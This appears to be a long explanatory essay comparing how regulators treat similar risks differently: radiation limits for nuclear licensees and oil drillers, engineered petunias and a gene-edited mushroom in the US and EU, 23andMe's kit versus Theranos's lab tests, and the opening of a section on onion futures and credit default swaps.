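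The commission complains that inspectors and companies came to read ALARA as a demand to cut doses "without a reasonable stopping point". It still plans to use the no-threshold model because it found no agreed alternative that was ready for regulation. Two large continuing studies of radiation workers have so far found that some cancer risks rise in line with dose even at low levels. As a stopping point, the proposal gives an example cost test of $5,200 per person-rem, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. A person-rem is 1,000 mrem to one person or the same total spread over several people. By the NRC's risk estimate, about 1,750 person-rem cause one death, so the test would justify spending roughly $9 million to prevent one. The median cancer rule in Morrall's table cost four times as much per life, in 1980s dollars.

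The NRC says that it wants its rules to be "consistent with the degree of risk reduction achieved", which implies that at very low doses they have not been. If the agency is right, part of the gap between the regulation of licensees and drillers comes from excessive caution on the nuclear side. Comments on the proposed rule closed on 31 August 2026, and the agency said in July that it expected to finish the rule within months.

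### How much of the difference the defence justifies

The risk of a reactor meltdown does not justify the difference in radium limits, because the limits for nuclear licensees apply equally to hospitals, universities and owners of industrial gauges, none of whom could cause a meltdown. Reactors are a tiny minority of the places that hold licences. Meltdown risk, which a tank of brine does not pose, is a good reason to require containment buildings, emergency plans and trained operators, and it probably justifies most of the difference in total burden between a nuclear plant and a gas well.

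State regulation narrows the gap more in some states than in others. According to the commission's 2007 rule, radiation programmes in many Agreement States covered some of the diffuse radium in oil, gas and mining waste, but the programmes varied. A driller in a strict state may face limits much like a licensee's. Radium is equally dangerous in every state, so these differences in regulation do not reflect differences in risk.

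The strongest defence of the looser rules is that the public receives very little radiation from this waste, as the headline in the Oil & Gas Journal suggests. Concentration alone is a poor guide to dose, which also depends on how much radium reaches a person and for how long. If drillers keep produced water away from rivers and water wells, the 41-fold difference in the table could mean almost no harm, and applying the full licensing system to every oil and gas well would be hard to justify.

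But under the NRC's current release rules, a licensee has to act on releases that could give a neighbour as little as 10 mrem in a year, a tenth of the public limit. A dose of that size does the same harm whether it comes from a university laboratory or a waste pit, yet the rules differ. Either the pit should be controlled too, or the laboratory is spending money for nothing. The NRC's proposal would reduce the difference by relaxing the rules for licensees, while EPA's 2019 decision left the federal rules for drilling waste as they were.

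## Genetically engineered plants: destroyed petunias and an unreviewed mushroom

The rules for a plant depend on how the breeder made it, so two plants with the same trait can face very different burdens. In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) let a gene-edited mushroom go ahead without a safety review. A year later several governments had orange petunias taken off sale and destroyed, although the scientists who assessed the flowers considered them almost harmless.

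### The petunias at Helsinki station

Ordinary petunias come in many colours, but not orange. Orange petals need a pigment called pelargonidin, and the petunia enzyme needed to make it barely acts on the raw material. In the 1980s, researchers in Cologne gave a laboratory petunia a maize gene for a less selective version of the enzyme, and the plant grew brick-red flowers. A breeding company licensed these plants and crossed them with garden varieties to get showy orange ones. According to Vainio, Mattila and colleagues (2023), the company never sold them because European rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) took effect in 1995.

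In the summer of 2015, two plant scientists at the University of Helsinki noticed bright orange petunias in the flower boxes at the city's railway station. They knew this was odd because their laboratory had once engineered orange petunias. Their paper, *Genetically engineered orange petunias on the market* (Bashandy and Teeri, 2017), describes how they got a sample from the city's gardeners, ordered seeds online and tested the DNA. Two varieties, including the prize-winning African Sunset, carried the maize gene in the same arrangement as the Cologne plants.

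Nobody has established how the engineered plants got into commercial breeding. Voorhuijzen, Prins and colleagues (2020), in *Molecular Characterization and Event-Specific Real-Time PCR Detection of Two Dissimilar Groups*, traced the petunias on the market to two separate genetic modifications. They also ruled out a commonly suspected source, the plants from Germany's first field trial of a modified crop.

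The Finnish food safety authority, Evira (2017), took the seeds and plants off sale on 27 April 2017 and had them destroyed. In June, New Zealand's government ordered the destruction of imported flowers and seeds, as NBR's *Editor's Insight* (2017) reported. In the United States, the breeder Selecta Klemm told USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) on 2 May that one of its varieties might be engineered. APHIS asked growers and shops to withdraw the plants, and several distributors destroyed theirs. By October the American count had reached at least 124 engineered varieties. Some were not orange, because breeders had unknowingly used engineered plants as parents for other colours. *Great Cause—Small Effect* (Haselmair-Gosch, Miosic and colleagues, 2018) reports that the recall caused economic losses worldwide.

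The petunias had to be destroyed because nobody had authorised them, not because they were dangerous. Voorhuijzen and colleagues report that Dutch and German advisory committees judged the risk to people and the environment negligible. In *USDA Confirms Distribution of Unauthorized GE Petunia* (2017), APHIS noted that petunias have no wild relatives in the United States to breed with, and told gardeners they need not do anything.

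The petunias were also hard for officials to spot. An engineered plant looks much like any other, and these had been on sale for years before two people who happened to know petunia chemistry noticed their colour. Once a laboratory had identified the inserted DNA, inspectors could run the same test on any petunia, and the rules then applied in full. A dangerous plant with an unremarkable colour might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

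American sales resumed in January 2021, after the breeder Westhoff petitioned APHIS to deregulate the flowers. APHIS's *USDA Announces Deregulation of Petunias Developed Using Genetic Engineering* lists the steps, including a plant pest risk assessment, an environmental assessment and a public comment period.

### Why plant-pest DNA became the trigger

A plant pest risk assessment is an odd requirement for a petunia. The reason goes back to 1986, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. The framework divided responsibility for genetic engineering among USDA, EPA and the FDA, and left them to use their existing statutes. For USDA, these were laws on quarantine, weeds and plant pests, meaning organisms that injure plants or make them sick.

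In 1987 APHIS therefore brought engineered plants under its rules as possible plant pests. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), the agency treated a plant as a pest if the developer had used a plant pest to create it. This covered most engineered plants at the time because the usual method relied on *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its own DNA into their cells. Engineers remove the tumour genes and use the bacterium to insert the gene they want. The finished plant is no more of a pest than its parent, but the developer had to prove that to the agency before selling it freely. This is screening in Huber's sense, with the bias against new things that he complained about.

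Specialists say a law has a process trigger if it covers a plant because of how it was made, and a product trigger if it covers a plant because of its traits, such as making a toxin or spreading like a weed. Although the 1987 rule was nominally about pests, in practice it had a process trigger and used plant-pest DNA as a proxy for risk.

The petunias show how loose that proxy was. Maize is not a plant pest, so the maize gene alone would not have brought the flowers under the American rule. But the Cologne researchers had attached it to a genetic switch from the cauliflower mosaic virus, which infects plants, and that switch very likely made the flowers illegal.

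### The mushroom

White button mushrooms turn brown because an enzyme helps make the dark pigment melanin. Yinong Yang, a plant scientist at Pennsylvania State University, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR/Cas9, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene for that enzyme. His mushrooms lost between 1 and 14 letters of DNA and browned more slowly.

To get the tool into the cells, Yang had used a ring of DNA that included a short sequence from *Agrobacterium*, a plant pest. The cells used this DNA for a while without adding it to their genome, and he kept only strains in which his tests found no foreign DNA. In October 2015 he asked APHIS to confirm that the mushroom was therefore outside its rules, and the agency agreed the following April.

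USDA gave two reasons for not regulating the mushroom, without quite saying that it had no authority over it. The mushroom contained no introduced genetic material, and APHIS had no reason to believe that it was a plant pest. The agency also checked its list of noxious weeds, which does not include button mushrooms. Its reply, published with Yang's letter as *Request for confirmation that transgene-free, CRISPR-edited mushroom is not a regulated article*, relied on Yang's account of his own tests and warned him that FDA or EPA rules might still apply. The Scientific American headline *Gene-Edited CRISPR Mushroom Escapes U.S. Regulation* is therefore accurate only for USDA.

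APHIS added that any mushrooms from the same experiment that had kept inserted DNA would need a notification or a permit. So two mushrooms that were equally slow to brown could have a different legal status because one still contained a fragment of inserted DNA.

The mushroom was probably a good candidate for light rules, since Yang had only switched off one of its genes. But a riskier organism could have passed in the same way. APHIS conceded this in January 2017, when it wrote that potentially harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation" if their developers had not used a plant pest. Its main concern was weeds, because developers had begun to engineer species that already had weedy traits. The agency has a separate power over noxious weeds, but it lists them by species or variety, so it could restrict an engineered version only by restricting the ordinary plant as well. This is a gap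 in the strict sense, because Congress gave USDA its weed powers to prevent exactly this harm.

### The American reform and the court ruling

APHIS had been trying to rewrite the rule since 2004. Its 2008 proposal, which would have added weed risk as a trigger, drew more than 88,000 comments, and the agency withdrew it in 2015. A 2017 proposal would have added weed risk and exempted plants that a breeder could have produced by traditional methods. It drew only 203 comments, but APHIS withdrew it within the year, citing complaints that it would hinder innovation. The final rule of May 2020 kept the exemption but left out the weed risk trigger.

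The 2020 rule moved American law towards a product trigger. APHIS would look at the new trait and how it worked in the plant, and the presence of plant-pest DNA no longer decided whether a plant was regulated. The rule exempted plants that conventional breeding could produce, plants whose combination of species, trait and mechanism APHIS had already found safe, and plants the agency had cleared under the inquiry process Yang used. At least 99 engineered plants had received exemptions by late 2024.

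Farming and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato struck the rule down. He found that APHIS had argued for more than a decade that it needed to consider weeds, then left them out of the rule without addressing those arguments. He also found that APHIS had justified the conventional-breeding exemption with a 1989 report that called the risks of ordinary breeding manageable, while ignoring a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study that concluded nobody should assume those risks are acceptable.

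The judge did not find that the exempted plants were dangerous. He upheld the exemption for familiar traits and the decision to stop requiring field-test data, because on those points APHIS had acknowledged the 2002 study and explained, based on 30 years of reviewing petitions, why it disagreed. The agency could in principle adopt much of the rule again if it gave better reasons, though he doubted that it would.

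APHIS went back to the older rules. It resumed handling permits and inquiries like Yang's in January 2025, notifications in February and petitions in March (APHIS, *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*), and clearances from before the ruling remained valid. The petition route was still in use in late 2026. In August the agency deregulated an American chestnut engineered to tolerate blight (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*), and in November it asked for comments on a petition to deregulate an engineered maize (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

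The groups that sued wanted closer oversight, and they may have got it for plants that the 2020 rule had exempted. But the ruling also restored the plant-pest trigger, which does not cover any edited plant that contains no pest DNA and is not itself a pest, however unusual its new trait.

### The European Union

European law openly regulates the method used to alter an organism. Directive 2001/18 defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. Nobody may market a GMO without an authorisation, which requires a risk assessment and later monitoring. The directive exempts plants made by mutagenesis, which means exposing seeds or cells to radiation or chemicals and keeping any useful mutants. Breeders had done this for decades before the directive.

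Gene editing also causes mutations, so developers hoped that the exemption covered it. In July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case brought by a French farmers' union, that the exemption covered only methods with a long record of safe use. This in effect grandfathered older methods, so a plant with many random changes from gamma rays needed no authorisation, while an edited plant with a single changed DNA letter needed full authorisation.

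The European Parliament and the Council changed this on 17 June 2026 with Regulation 2026/1388. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, and the existing GMO rules cover edited plants until then, according to the European Commission. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents the law as a shift in focus from how breeders make a plant to its final genetic makeup. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which remain subject to the GMO rules, including risk assessment and authorisation.

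Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides never qualify for category 1. This rule is based on the trait, but it applies only to edited plants. A breeder who produces herbicide tolerance through chemical mutation is still exempt from the GMO rules.

The law also leaves much of the old system in place. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that it offers no route for edited farm animals or microorganisms. Yang's mushroom is a fungus, so it would presumably stay under the 2001 directive.

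### One trait, four methods

A breeder could try to produce an orange petunia in several ways, which makes it possible to compare the rules. Vainio and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the petunia's own enzyme that would let the plant make the pigment pelargonidin. Changing one DNA letter helped only a little, and the best plant produced 18 micrograms per gram of petal. With three letters changed, the best plant produced 146, compared with 251 for their best plant with the maize gene and 329 for African Sunset. They inserted the altered gene with *Agrobacterium*, but suggested that a breeder could make the same changes by editing the plant's own gene.

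A natural mutant would work just as well, and breeders could cross it into garden varieties. But a particular DNA letter mutates in roughly one plant in 100 million, and the colour would show only in plants with certain other mutations. Radiation or chemicals make the mutation more likely but also change other genes.

| Method | United States, late 2026 | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
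| Crossing with a natural mutant | No engineering rules | No GMO rules | No GMO rules |
| Radiation or chemical mutation | No engineering rules | Exempt from GMO rules | Exempt from GMO rules |
| Inserting the maize gene with *Agrobacterium* | Notification or permit, until APHIS deregulates the plant | Risk assessment and authorisation | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Editing three letters, with no foreign DNA left | Not regulated by USDA, on the reasoning in the mushroom letter | Risk assessment and authorisation | Very probably category 1 |

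The entry in the last cell is likely because the Commission's 2023 proposal treated plants with up to 20 substituted letters as equivalent to conventional ones. The equivalence is partly a fiction, since three particular letters will almost never change together by chance in one plant, and no breeder could realistically have found this petunia by conventional means. The number of changes is another proxy, measuring how far a plant is from the familiar category, but a single changed letter can matter more than 20 if it falls in the wrong gene.

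The flower is the same colour in every row, and nothing suggests that it is more dangerous in one than in another, which is strong evidence that categories shape the burden. Legibility plays a smaller part. A laboratory can find foreign DNA in a petal, but if a plant has only lost or swapped a few letters of DNA, a test can't show whether gene editing, gamma rays or chance caused the change. Europe's current rule on edited plants is therefore hard to enforce unless developers are honest, yet European legislators and judges kept it for years.

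### What approval costs, and what reviewers found about safety

Bashandy and Teeri argue that regulating plants by how they were made rules out small improvements, because approval costs more than the plant can earn. They give no figure. The best-known estimate comes from a 2011 survey of large seed companies, which the consultancy Phillips McDougall carried out for the industry association CropLife International. It put the average cost of bringing an engineered trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory testing and registration. The companies stood to benefit from a high estimate, and the figure covers major crops that they sell in many countries. Even a small fraction of it would be more than a new shade of petunia could earn.

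Their claim is a little too strong for the United States, since Westhoff did win approval for a petunia through the petition process. But gardeners had already grown Westhoff's varieties for years, and two European committees had published favourable opinions. A breeder starting with an untested flower would have had neither advantage.

The main safety review, the US National Academies' 2016 report *Genetically Engineered Crops*, found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventionally bred ones. It also found no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems, although herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem for farmers. The report recommended that regulators decide which plants to test based on each plant's novelty and possible hazards rather than how it was bred.

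The report is good evidence that genetic engineering is not dangerous in itself. It is weaker evidence that review is unnecessary, because most of the crops it examined had been through review. If regulators or companies had stopped some unsafe ones, the crops left on sale would look safe for that reason.

### The defence of process triggers

The 2002 study that undid the American exemption contains the best argument for process triggers. Its committee agreed that engineering creates no new categories of risk and expected most engineered plants to do little environmental harm. It still considered engineering a useful and justifiable trigger, because officials can't identify the exceptions without examining the trait, the plant and the place where it will grow. On this view, the trigger only determines which plants get an initial review.

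One reply to this argument is that if nobody knows which new plants are risky, officials should also review plants produced by radiation and crossing. The 2002 committee did doubt that all of those are acceptable, but no American or European rule on engineered organisms requires such a review. APHIS's more practical reply is that after three decades of petitions, it can predict a plant's pest risk from the new trait. That is convincing for traits the agency has seen before but much less so for new ones, especially since it has not usually assessed engineered plants under its weed rules.

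Other defenders care more about the effects on farmers than about whether the plants are safe. Pollen from engineered crops can blow into the fields of organic farmers, who may then have to pay for testing, barriers or clean seed. Donato accepted that several farmers faced a real likelihood of this, which gave them the right to sue. The harm does not depend on whether the crop is safe to eat, so a product trigger based only on health would not cover it. Jim Goodman of the National Family Farm Coalition, one of the groups that sued, said in Organic & Non-GMO Insights' *Victory! Federal Court Strikes Down Lax GMO Rules* (2024) that farmers will get no fairness in the seed market if companies decide on the approval of their own patented products.

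Consumer choice also depends on keeping track of the method, because people who don't want to buy engineered food, whatever the evidence on safety, can't otherwise avoid it. The European law bans edited plants from organic production, and The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) describes added safeguards, including farmers' right to save and replant seed. Critics thought this was too little, and a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

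These are good reasons to record how breeders make plants and to tell buyers. They don't justify asking for the same safety file for an orange flower as for an insecticidal maize, because a register or a label would give organic farmers and shoppers what they need at a far lower cost. Any rule based on method is also limited, because growers can only keep records of engineering they know about, and the breeders who sold at least 124 illegal petunia varieties apparently did not know the plants were engineered.

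## Medical tests: 23andMe's saliva kit and Theranos's laboratory

American rules for a medical test depend on who makes it and where they run it, much as the rules for an engineered plant depend on its origin. In late 2013 two California companies were promising the public an easier way to get tested. 23andMe sent customers a tube for their saliva and reported what their genes implied about their health. Theranos, whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, was later convicted of defrauding investors, sold blood tests through pharmacies and promised to use far less blood than usual. That November the FDA told 23andMe to stop selling its kit. Theranos was selling its tests with almost no FDA review, and inspectors did not conclude that its laboratory was endangering patients until two years later.

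### Why the FDA could stop the saliva kit

Federal law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Officials judge that intention largely by what the maker tells customers. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) to 23andMe quoted the company's website, which advertised "health reports on 254 diseases and conditions" and called the service a "first step in prevention". A kit that analysed the same saliva only to tell people about their ancestry would not have met the definition.

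The law sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of class I devices mainly have to register, report injuries and follow good manufacturing practice, as the FDA explains in *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024). Class II adds requirements such as performance standards, and class III requires the FDA's approval before sale. Any type of device that was not on the market by 28 May 1976 starts in class III, however harmless it is. It stays there unless the FDA reclassifies it or finds it substantially equivalent to a device already in a lower class. Congress thus made screening the default for new devices, as Huber's pattern predicts.

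23andMe had been selling the service for more than five years when the letter arrived. FDA staff had been discussing the service with the company since July 2009, in more than 14 meetings and hundreds of emails. The company applied for clearance of several reports in 2012, but it did not send the further information the agency asked for, and the applications lapsed. In January 2013 the company wrote that it was finishing some studies and planning others. The FDA heard nothing after May, and then noticed that 23andMe had begun advertising on television.

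Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013) notes that distributing a device like the saliva kit without approval is a federal crime. Three days after the FDA's letter, 23andMe (2013) replied that it had not met the agency's expectations "regarding timeline and communication".

The kit was easy to see and clearly fell into an existing category, but the FDA still took more than four years to act. The category gave the FDA the power to stop the sales, and the company's silence and television campaign probably explain why the agency used it when it did.

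Once the FDA was treating the kit as a medical device, risk did affect its decisions somewhat. It singled out the reports on drug response and on the BRCA genes, some variants of which greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. It had also considered putting some of the other reports in class II and had suggested labelling changes to make this easier. But its order to stop covered the whole service, including reports that nobody had called dangerous. The company later won approval for some of its reports, and now describes itself as the only one with several FDA clearances for genetic health reports.

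### Why Theranos's tests needed no approval

The FDA believed that the same statute covered blood tests, including those a laboratory invents for its own use, but since 1976 it had chosen not to enforce the device rules against most of these in-house tests. The agency calls a test a laboratory-developed test (LDT) if a single laboratory, certified for complex testing, designs, makes and uses it.

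This policy was reasonable in 1976, when laboratories made these tests in small numbers for local patients, often for rare diseases, and specialists ran them by hand for doctors in the same institution. The policy stayed the same as large companies began to take samples from all over the country and run them in huge volumes, using software and instruments that the FDA had not cleared for medical use.

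The FDA made some exceptions to the policy, including tests sold directly to consumers. This is why a laboratory certificate did not help 23andMe, whose samples also went to certified laboratories, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA wants 23andMe's test off the market, citing risk to patients*.

The certificate comes from a separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces. *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (Sundling, 2026) traces the law to scandals over negligent laboratories, especially those whose rushed staff missed cancers in Pap smears. Congress therefore wrote it to deal with careless work on familiar tests. It requires qualified staff and routine quality control, and inspectors check for both.

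A laboratory that invents a test must also measure how accurate and precise it is before using it on patients. This establishes analytical validity, meaning that the test correctly measures a substance or reads a gene. Clinical validity means that the result is related to a disease. CLIA "did not require the tests to show clinical validity", according to the National Center for Health Research's *FDA Brings Lab Tests Under Its Oversight*. A laboratory could therefore sell a cancer test that measured a protein perfectly even if the protein had no connection with cancer.

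That gap matters a lot for new genetic tests, but it hardly explains Theranos. Doctors already knew what blood counts and clotting times meant. The doubt was whether the company measured them correctly, which CLIA does cover. The weakness in its case was that nobody outside the laboratory had to review the evidence before the company began testing patients.

### How regulators reached the laboratory

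Inspectors visited Theranos in December 2013, weeks after the FDA's letter to 23andMe. According to Fortune (2016), they found problems then too, but the company kept selling tests.

The FDA eventually acted against Theranos over its blood-collection tube, although it had chosen not to review the company's tests. G2 Intelligence's *CMS Issues Deficiency Letter to Theranos* (2016) reports that in 2015 the agency released documents treating the tube, called the "nanotainer", as a class II device. Theranos had no clearance for that use. The policy on in-house tests covered only what happened inside one laboratory, but the tubes had to travel between the pharmacies and the laboratory. The action therefore depended on the tube's legal status, which had little to do with whether the test results were accurate.

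CMS found the more serious problem. It finished a new inspection on 23 December 2015, and the wording of its letters shows that a complaint partly prompted it. As with the petunias, officials seem to have relied partly on an outsider to tell them where to look. On 25 January 2016 CMS sent Theranos a list of deficiencies and told it that those in hematology, the testing of blood cells and clotting, put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The agency's definition of that term covers violations that have caused, are causing or are likely to cause serious injury or death (Washington Post, 2016).

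Theranos had ten days to fix the problems. On 18 March CMS rejected its reply because it contained no credible claim of compliance and no acceptable evidence that Theranos had corrected anything. Dark Daily (2016) reported that CMS moved to revoke the laboratory's licence and impose a two-year ban.

KQED's *Government Says Theranos Lab Problems Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patients* reports that Theranos objected that the most serious finding concerned only hematology, not the whole laboratory. That was true, though the inspectors had also found the laboratory's director, technical supervisor and testing staff deficient. Hematology deficiencies were also rare, found in only 95 of more than 17,000 inspected laboratories, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*.

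CLIA worked, but only after Theranos had been selling tests for about two years. Huber's distinction explains the delay. The FDA could stop 23andMe because the company had not proved its reports were accurate, whereas CMS had to find specific faults in Theranos's laboratory, give the company time to answer, and then explain why the answer was not good enough.

### Which test was more dangerous

The two cases can be compared directly because both involve warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much warfarin causes bleeding, and too little lets clots form. 23andMe reported on genes that affect how people respond to the drug, and the FDA feared that customers with a wrong result would change their own dose. The agency added that doctors normally control this danger by monitoring a patient's INR, a standard measure of how fast blood clots.

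Laboratories calculate the INR from the prothrombin time test, which Dark Daily reports was among the tests behind CMS's finding of immediate jeopardy at Theranos. A patient with a wrong gene report still had the clotting test as a safeguard if they kept seeing their doctor. But if the clotting test was wrong, the doctor would adjust the dose based on the wrong result. For people on warfarin, the clotting test, which the FDA left alone, was therefore more dangerous than the gene report.

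The evidence against the two companies also differs. The FDA wrote that it had no assurance that 23andMe's tests worked, and described what could happen if they did not, but it named no customer who had received a wrong result or come to harm. CMS had inspected Theranos's laboratory and found faults. Its finding of immediate jeopardy does not prove that anybody was injured, because the definition includes harm that is only likely. Still, faults found by inspectors are better evidence of danger than a company's unfinished studies.

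The FDA's worry about the BRCA reports was still reasonable, because even a very accurate test produces many false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose one customer in 400 carries a dangerous variant, and a test finds every carrier but wrongly flags one non-carrier in 1,000. Among 100,000 customers, it would identify 250 carriers and wrongly flag about 100 other people, so more than a quarter of the positive results would be false. A careful doctor would repeat the test before recommending surgery. But a woman who gets a false negative is unlikely to be retested, and she may skip the screening she needs.

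23andMe's reports on cancer risk could do harm, and the FDA had good reason to ask the company for evidence. But it is hard to defend that the agency asked for none from Theranos, when doctors were using its laboratory's results to set doses.

### The FDA's 2024 rule

On 6 May 2024 the FDA tried to bring laboratories' in-house tests under the same rules as other manufacturers' tests. It added "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products, and announced that it would end its policy of not enforcing its rules on most of these tests. Laboratories would have had to report injuries from May 2025 and list their tests from May 2026, and the last group of tests would have needed review before sale from May 2028.

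Legibility was a large part of the FDA's argument. There was no reliable inventory of the tests on the American market, because laboratories did not have to register the ones they had developed. The agency gave the example of biotin, a vitamin supplement. After reports from several manufacturers showed that high doses could distort certain blood tests, the FDA found the affected tests in its database and got their makers to redesign them. It could not do the same for laboratories' own tests, and warned that some might still be giving wrong results.

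This case complicates the claim that rules follow whatever officials can see. Officials could see the laboratories, since each one has an address, a certificate and regular inspections. But the FDA could not see their tests because it had decided decades earlier not to make laboratories list them. Light regulation was therefore a cause of the lack of legibility as well as a result of it.

The FDA also had evidence that some of the tests were poor. New York State, which reviews such tests itself, reported that more than half of laboratories' original applications could not be approved because of problems such as design flaws and inadequate data. In one comparison with an FDA-authorised test, only seven of 19 laboratories reported every genetic variant correctly, and a reanalysis raised that number to eight.

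The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), which represents about 3,100 laboratory doctors and scientists, counters with evidence that in-house molecular tests have performed excellently for a decade or more in proficiency surveys, where laboratories test standard samples. Both findings may be right. The surveys cover commonly tested substances, while New York's reviewers see applications for newly designed tests, which are the ones that review before sale is meant to catch.

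The rule would again have favored existing products over new ones. The FDA planned to exempt tests already on sale from premarket review and most of its manufacturing quality rules, because it feared patients would otherwise lose tests they relied on. If the agency had adopted such a rule in 2014, Theranos could have kept selling its existing tests without review, although it would have had to list them and report injuries.

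### The laboratories' case and the Texas ruling

The American Clinical Laboratory Association, a trade group, sued over the rule. ACLA (2024) argued that a laboratory test is a professional service, not a manufactured product shipped across state lines. It said Congress had written CLIA for such services and had never given the FDA power over them. The Association for Molecular Pathology, which won its own challenge to the rule, prefers to call the tests "laboratory developed procedures" for the same reason.

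The FDA replied that the legal definition of a device does not depend on who makes it. It noted that many laboratories use the same materials and technology as kit manufacturers, for the same patients. This is a convincing point about risk, because a wrong result does the same harm whoever designed the test, but the lawsuit was about what Congress had authorised.

The laboratories also had a practical argument. According to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), a coalition of health care organisations feared that the rule would burden laboratories financially, stifle innovation and compromise patient care. The FDA partly agreed, accepting that some laboratories could never recover the cost of compliance on tests for patients with no alternative, the same problem Huber's pesticide maker faced. It planned to exempt some of these tests from review.

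On 31 March 2025 the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas struck the rule down because it exceeded the FDA's authority. The agency did not appeal, and on 19 September it deleted the ten words.

When the FDA deleted the rule, its notice, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), gave a central estimate that the change would save about $1.4 billion a year but lose about $3.7 billion a year in benefits, mainly to patients' health, for a net loss of about $2.3 billion a year. The FDA cautioned that the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the change could be a net gain, and that it could not estimate the effect on innovation. The benefits also depend on a guess about how many misdiagnoses the rule would have prevented. But the estimate could not have changed the outcome, because the court had already decided that a laboratory's test did not belong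 in the category of medical devices.

### The position in 2026

The laboratories' victory left open whether CLIA itself should be stricter. In May 2026 Neal Dunn, a Republican congressman from Florida, introduced a bill that would settle the dispute in their favour but require more of them (U.S. Congress' *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (2026)). Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act (Enhancing CLIA Act) of 2026* (2026) describes its terms, which the last column of the table summarises.

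| | FDA device rules | CLIA in 2026 | Dunn's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before sale | Yes, for moderate and high risk | No | No, but laboratories may ask for one |
| Evidence that the result relates to a disease | Required | Not explicitly required | Required |
| Central list of tests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Injuries from wrong results | Makers report them to the FDA | Officials follow up complaints one laboratory at a time | Laboratories report them to CMS, within five days for a death |

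Under the bill, CMS could order a laboratory to stop offering a test, but only after receiving credible information that the test fell short and giving the laboratory a chance to respond. A laboratory could avoid such an order by getting the FDA, New York State or a government-certified company to confirm the test in advance. The bill set standards and left advance review voluntary. It would have given CMS a list of Theranos's tests and reports of any serious injuries, but it would not have delayed the tests' sale.

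The bill is unlikely to pass before it lapses at the end of the current Congress in January 2027. It had no cosponsors and no Senate version in June, and Dunn is retiring at the end of the year, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026).

CMS could make some of the same changes without Congress. In July it asked for comments on updating the CLIA regulations, which have changed little since 1992. Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026) lists the questions, including how laboratories check the tests they design themselves. The Association for Molecular Pathology replied that CMS should explicitly require laboratories to establish clinical validity, which it said good ones already do. It would accept a wide range of evidence, including case studies and published literature as well as clinical trials. Sundling, a pathologist, also wants stricter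 rules on in-house tests, but she expects the government to propose looser ones and objects that it dissolved the committee that advised on the rules.

The laboratories and their critics now agree that someone should show a new test is medically meaningful, but they disagree about whether anyone outside the laboratory should check before patients rely on it.

The next gaps may appear in data analysis and breath testing. Some companies now analyse data from outside laboratories, increasingly with AI, and never handle a sample. CMS's guidance suggests that they need no certificate, although a mistake in the analysis can mislead a doctor as badly as a mistake in the laboratory. Researchers are also developing breath tests for cancer, and companies have had to ask CMS whether a law about materials from the human body covers breath.

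## Derivatives before 2008: onion futures banned, credit default swaps exempt

The FDA left laboratories' own tests alone in 1976 partly because specialists ran them for doctors who could judge the results. In 2000 Congress made a similar assumption about banks and large companies, and exempted most private financial contracts between them from regulation. Eight years later the insurance company American International Group (AIG), which had sold many of these contracts, needed a government rescue. Trading in onion futures has been illegal since 1958.

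### A bet on onions and a bet on a loan

Futures and swaps are both derivatives, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025) defines as contracts that take their value from another asset.

A futures contract fixes a price now for goods that the seller will deliver later. Suppose a farmer has 1,000 bags of onions in October and sells March futures on them at $2 a bag. If the price in March is $1.20, she gets $1,200 for her onions and gains $800 on the futures. If the price is $2.50, she gets $2,500 and loses $500. Either way she ends up with $2,000, and whoever bought the futures has taken on her risk. Futures trade on an exchange, which takes a deposit from both sides and settles gains and losses every day. If the price moves 10 cents, the loser pays $100 that evening, so it is hard for anyone to build up a large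 unpaid debt.

A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. Suppose a bank holds a $10 million bond and pays another firm 0.2% a year, or $20,000, for protection. If the borrower defaults and the bank recovers only 40%, the seller of the swap owes it the missing $6 million. The seller would need 300 years of fees to cover that loss, but the fees look like free income until a borrower defaults. Before 2010 the two sides arranged these swaps privately, or "over the counter" (OTC), and decided between themselves whether anyone had to put down a deposit. The buyer did not have to own the bond.

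### The onion ban

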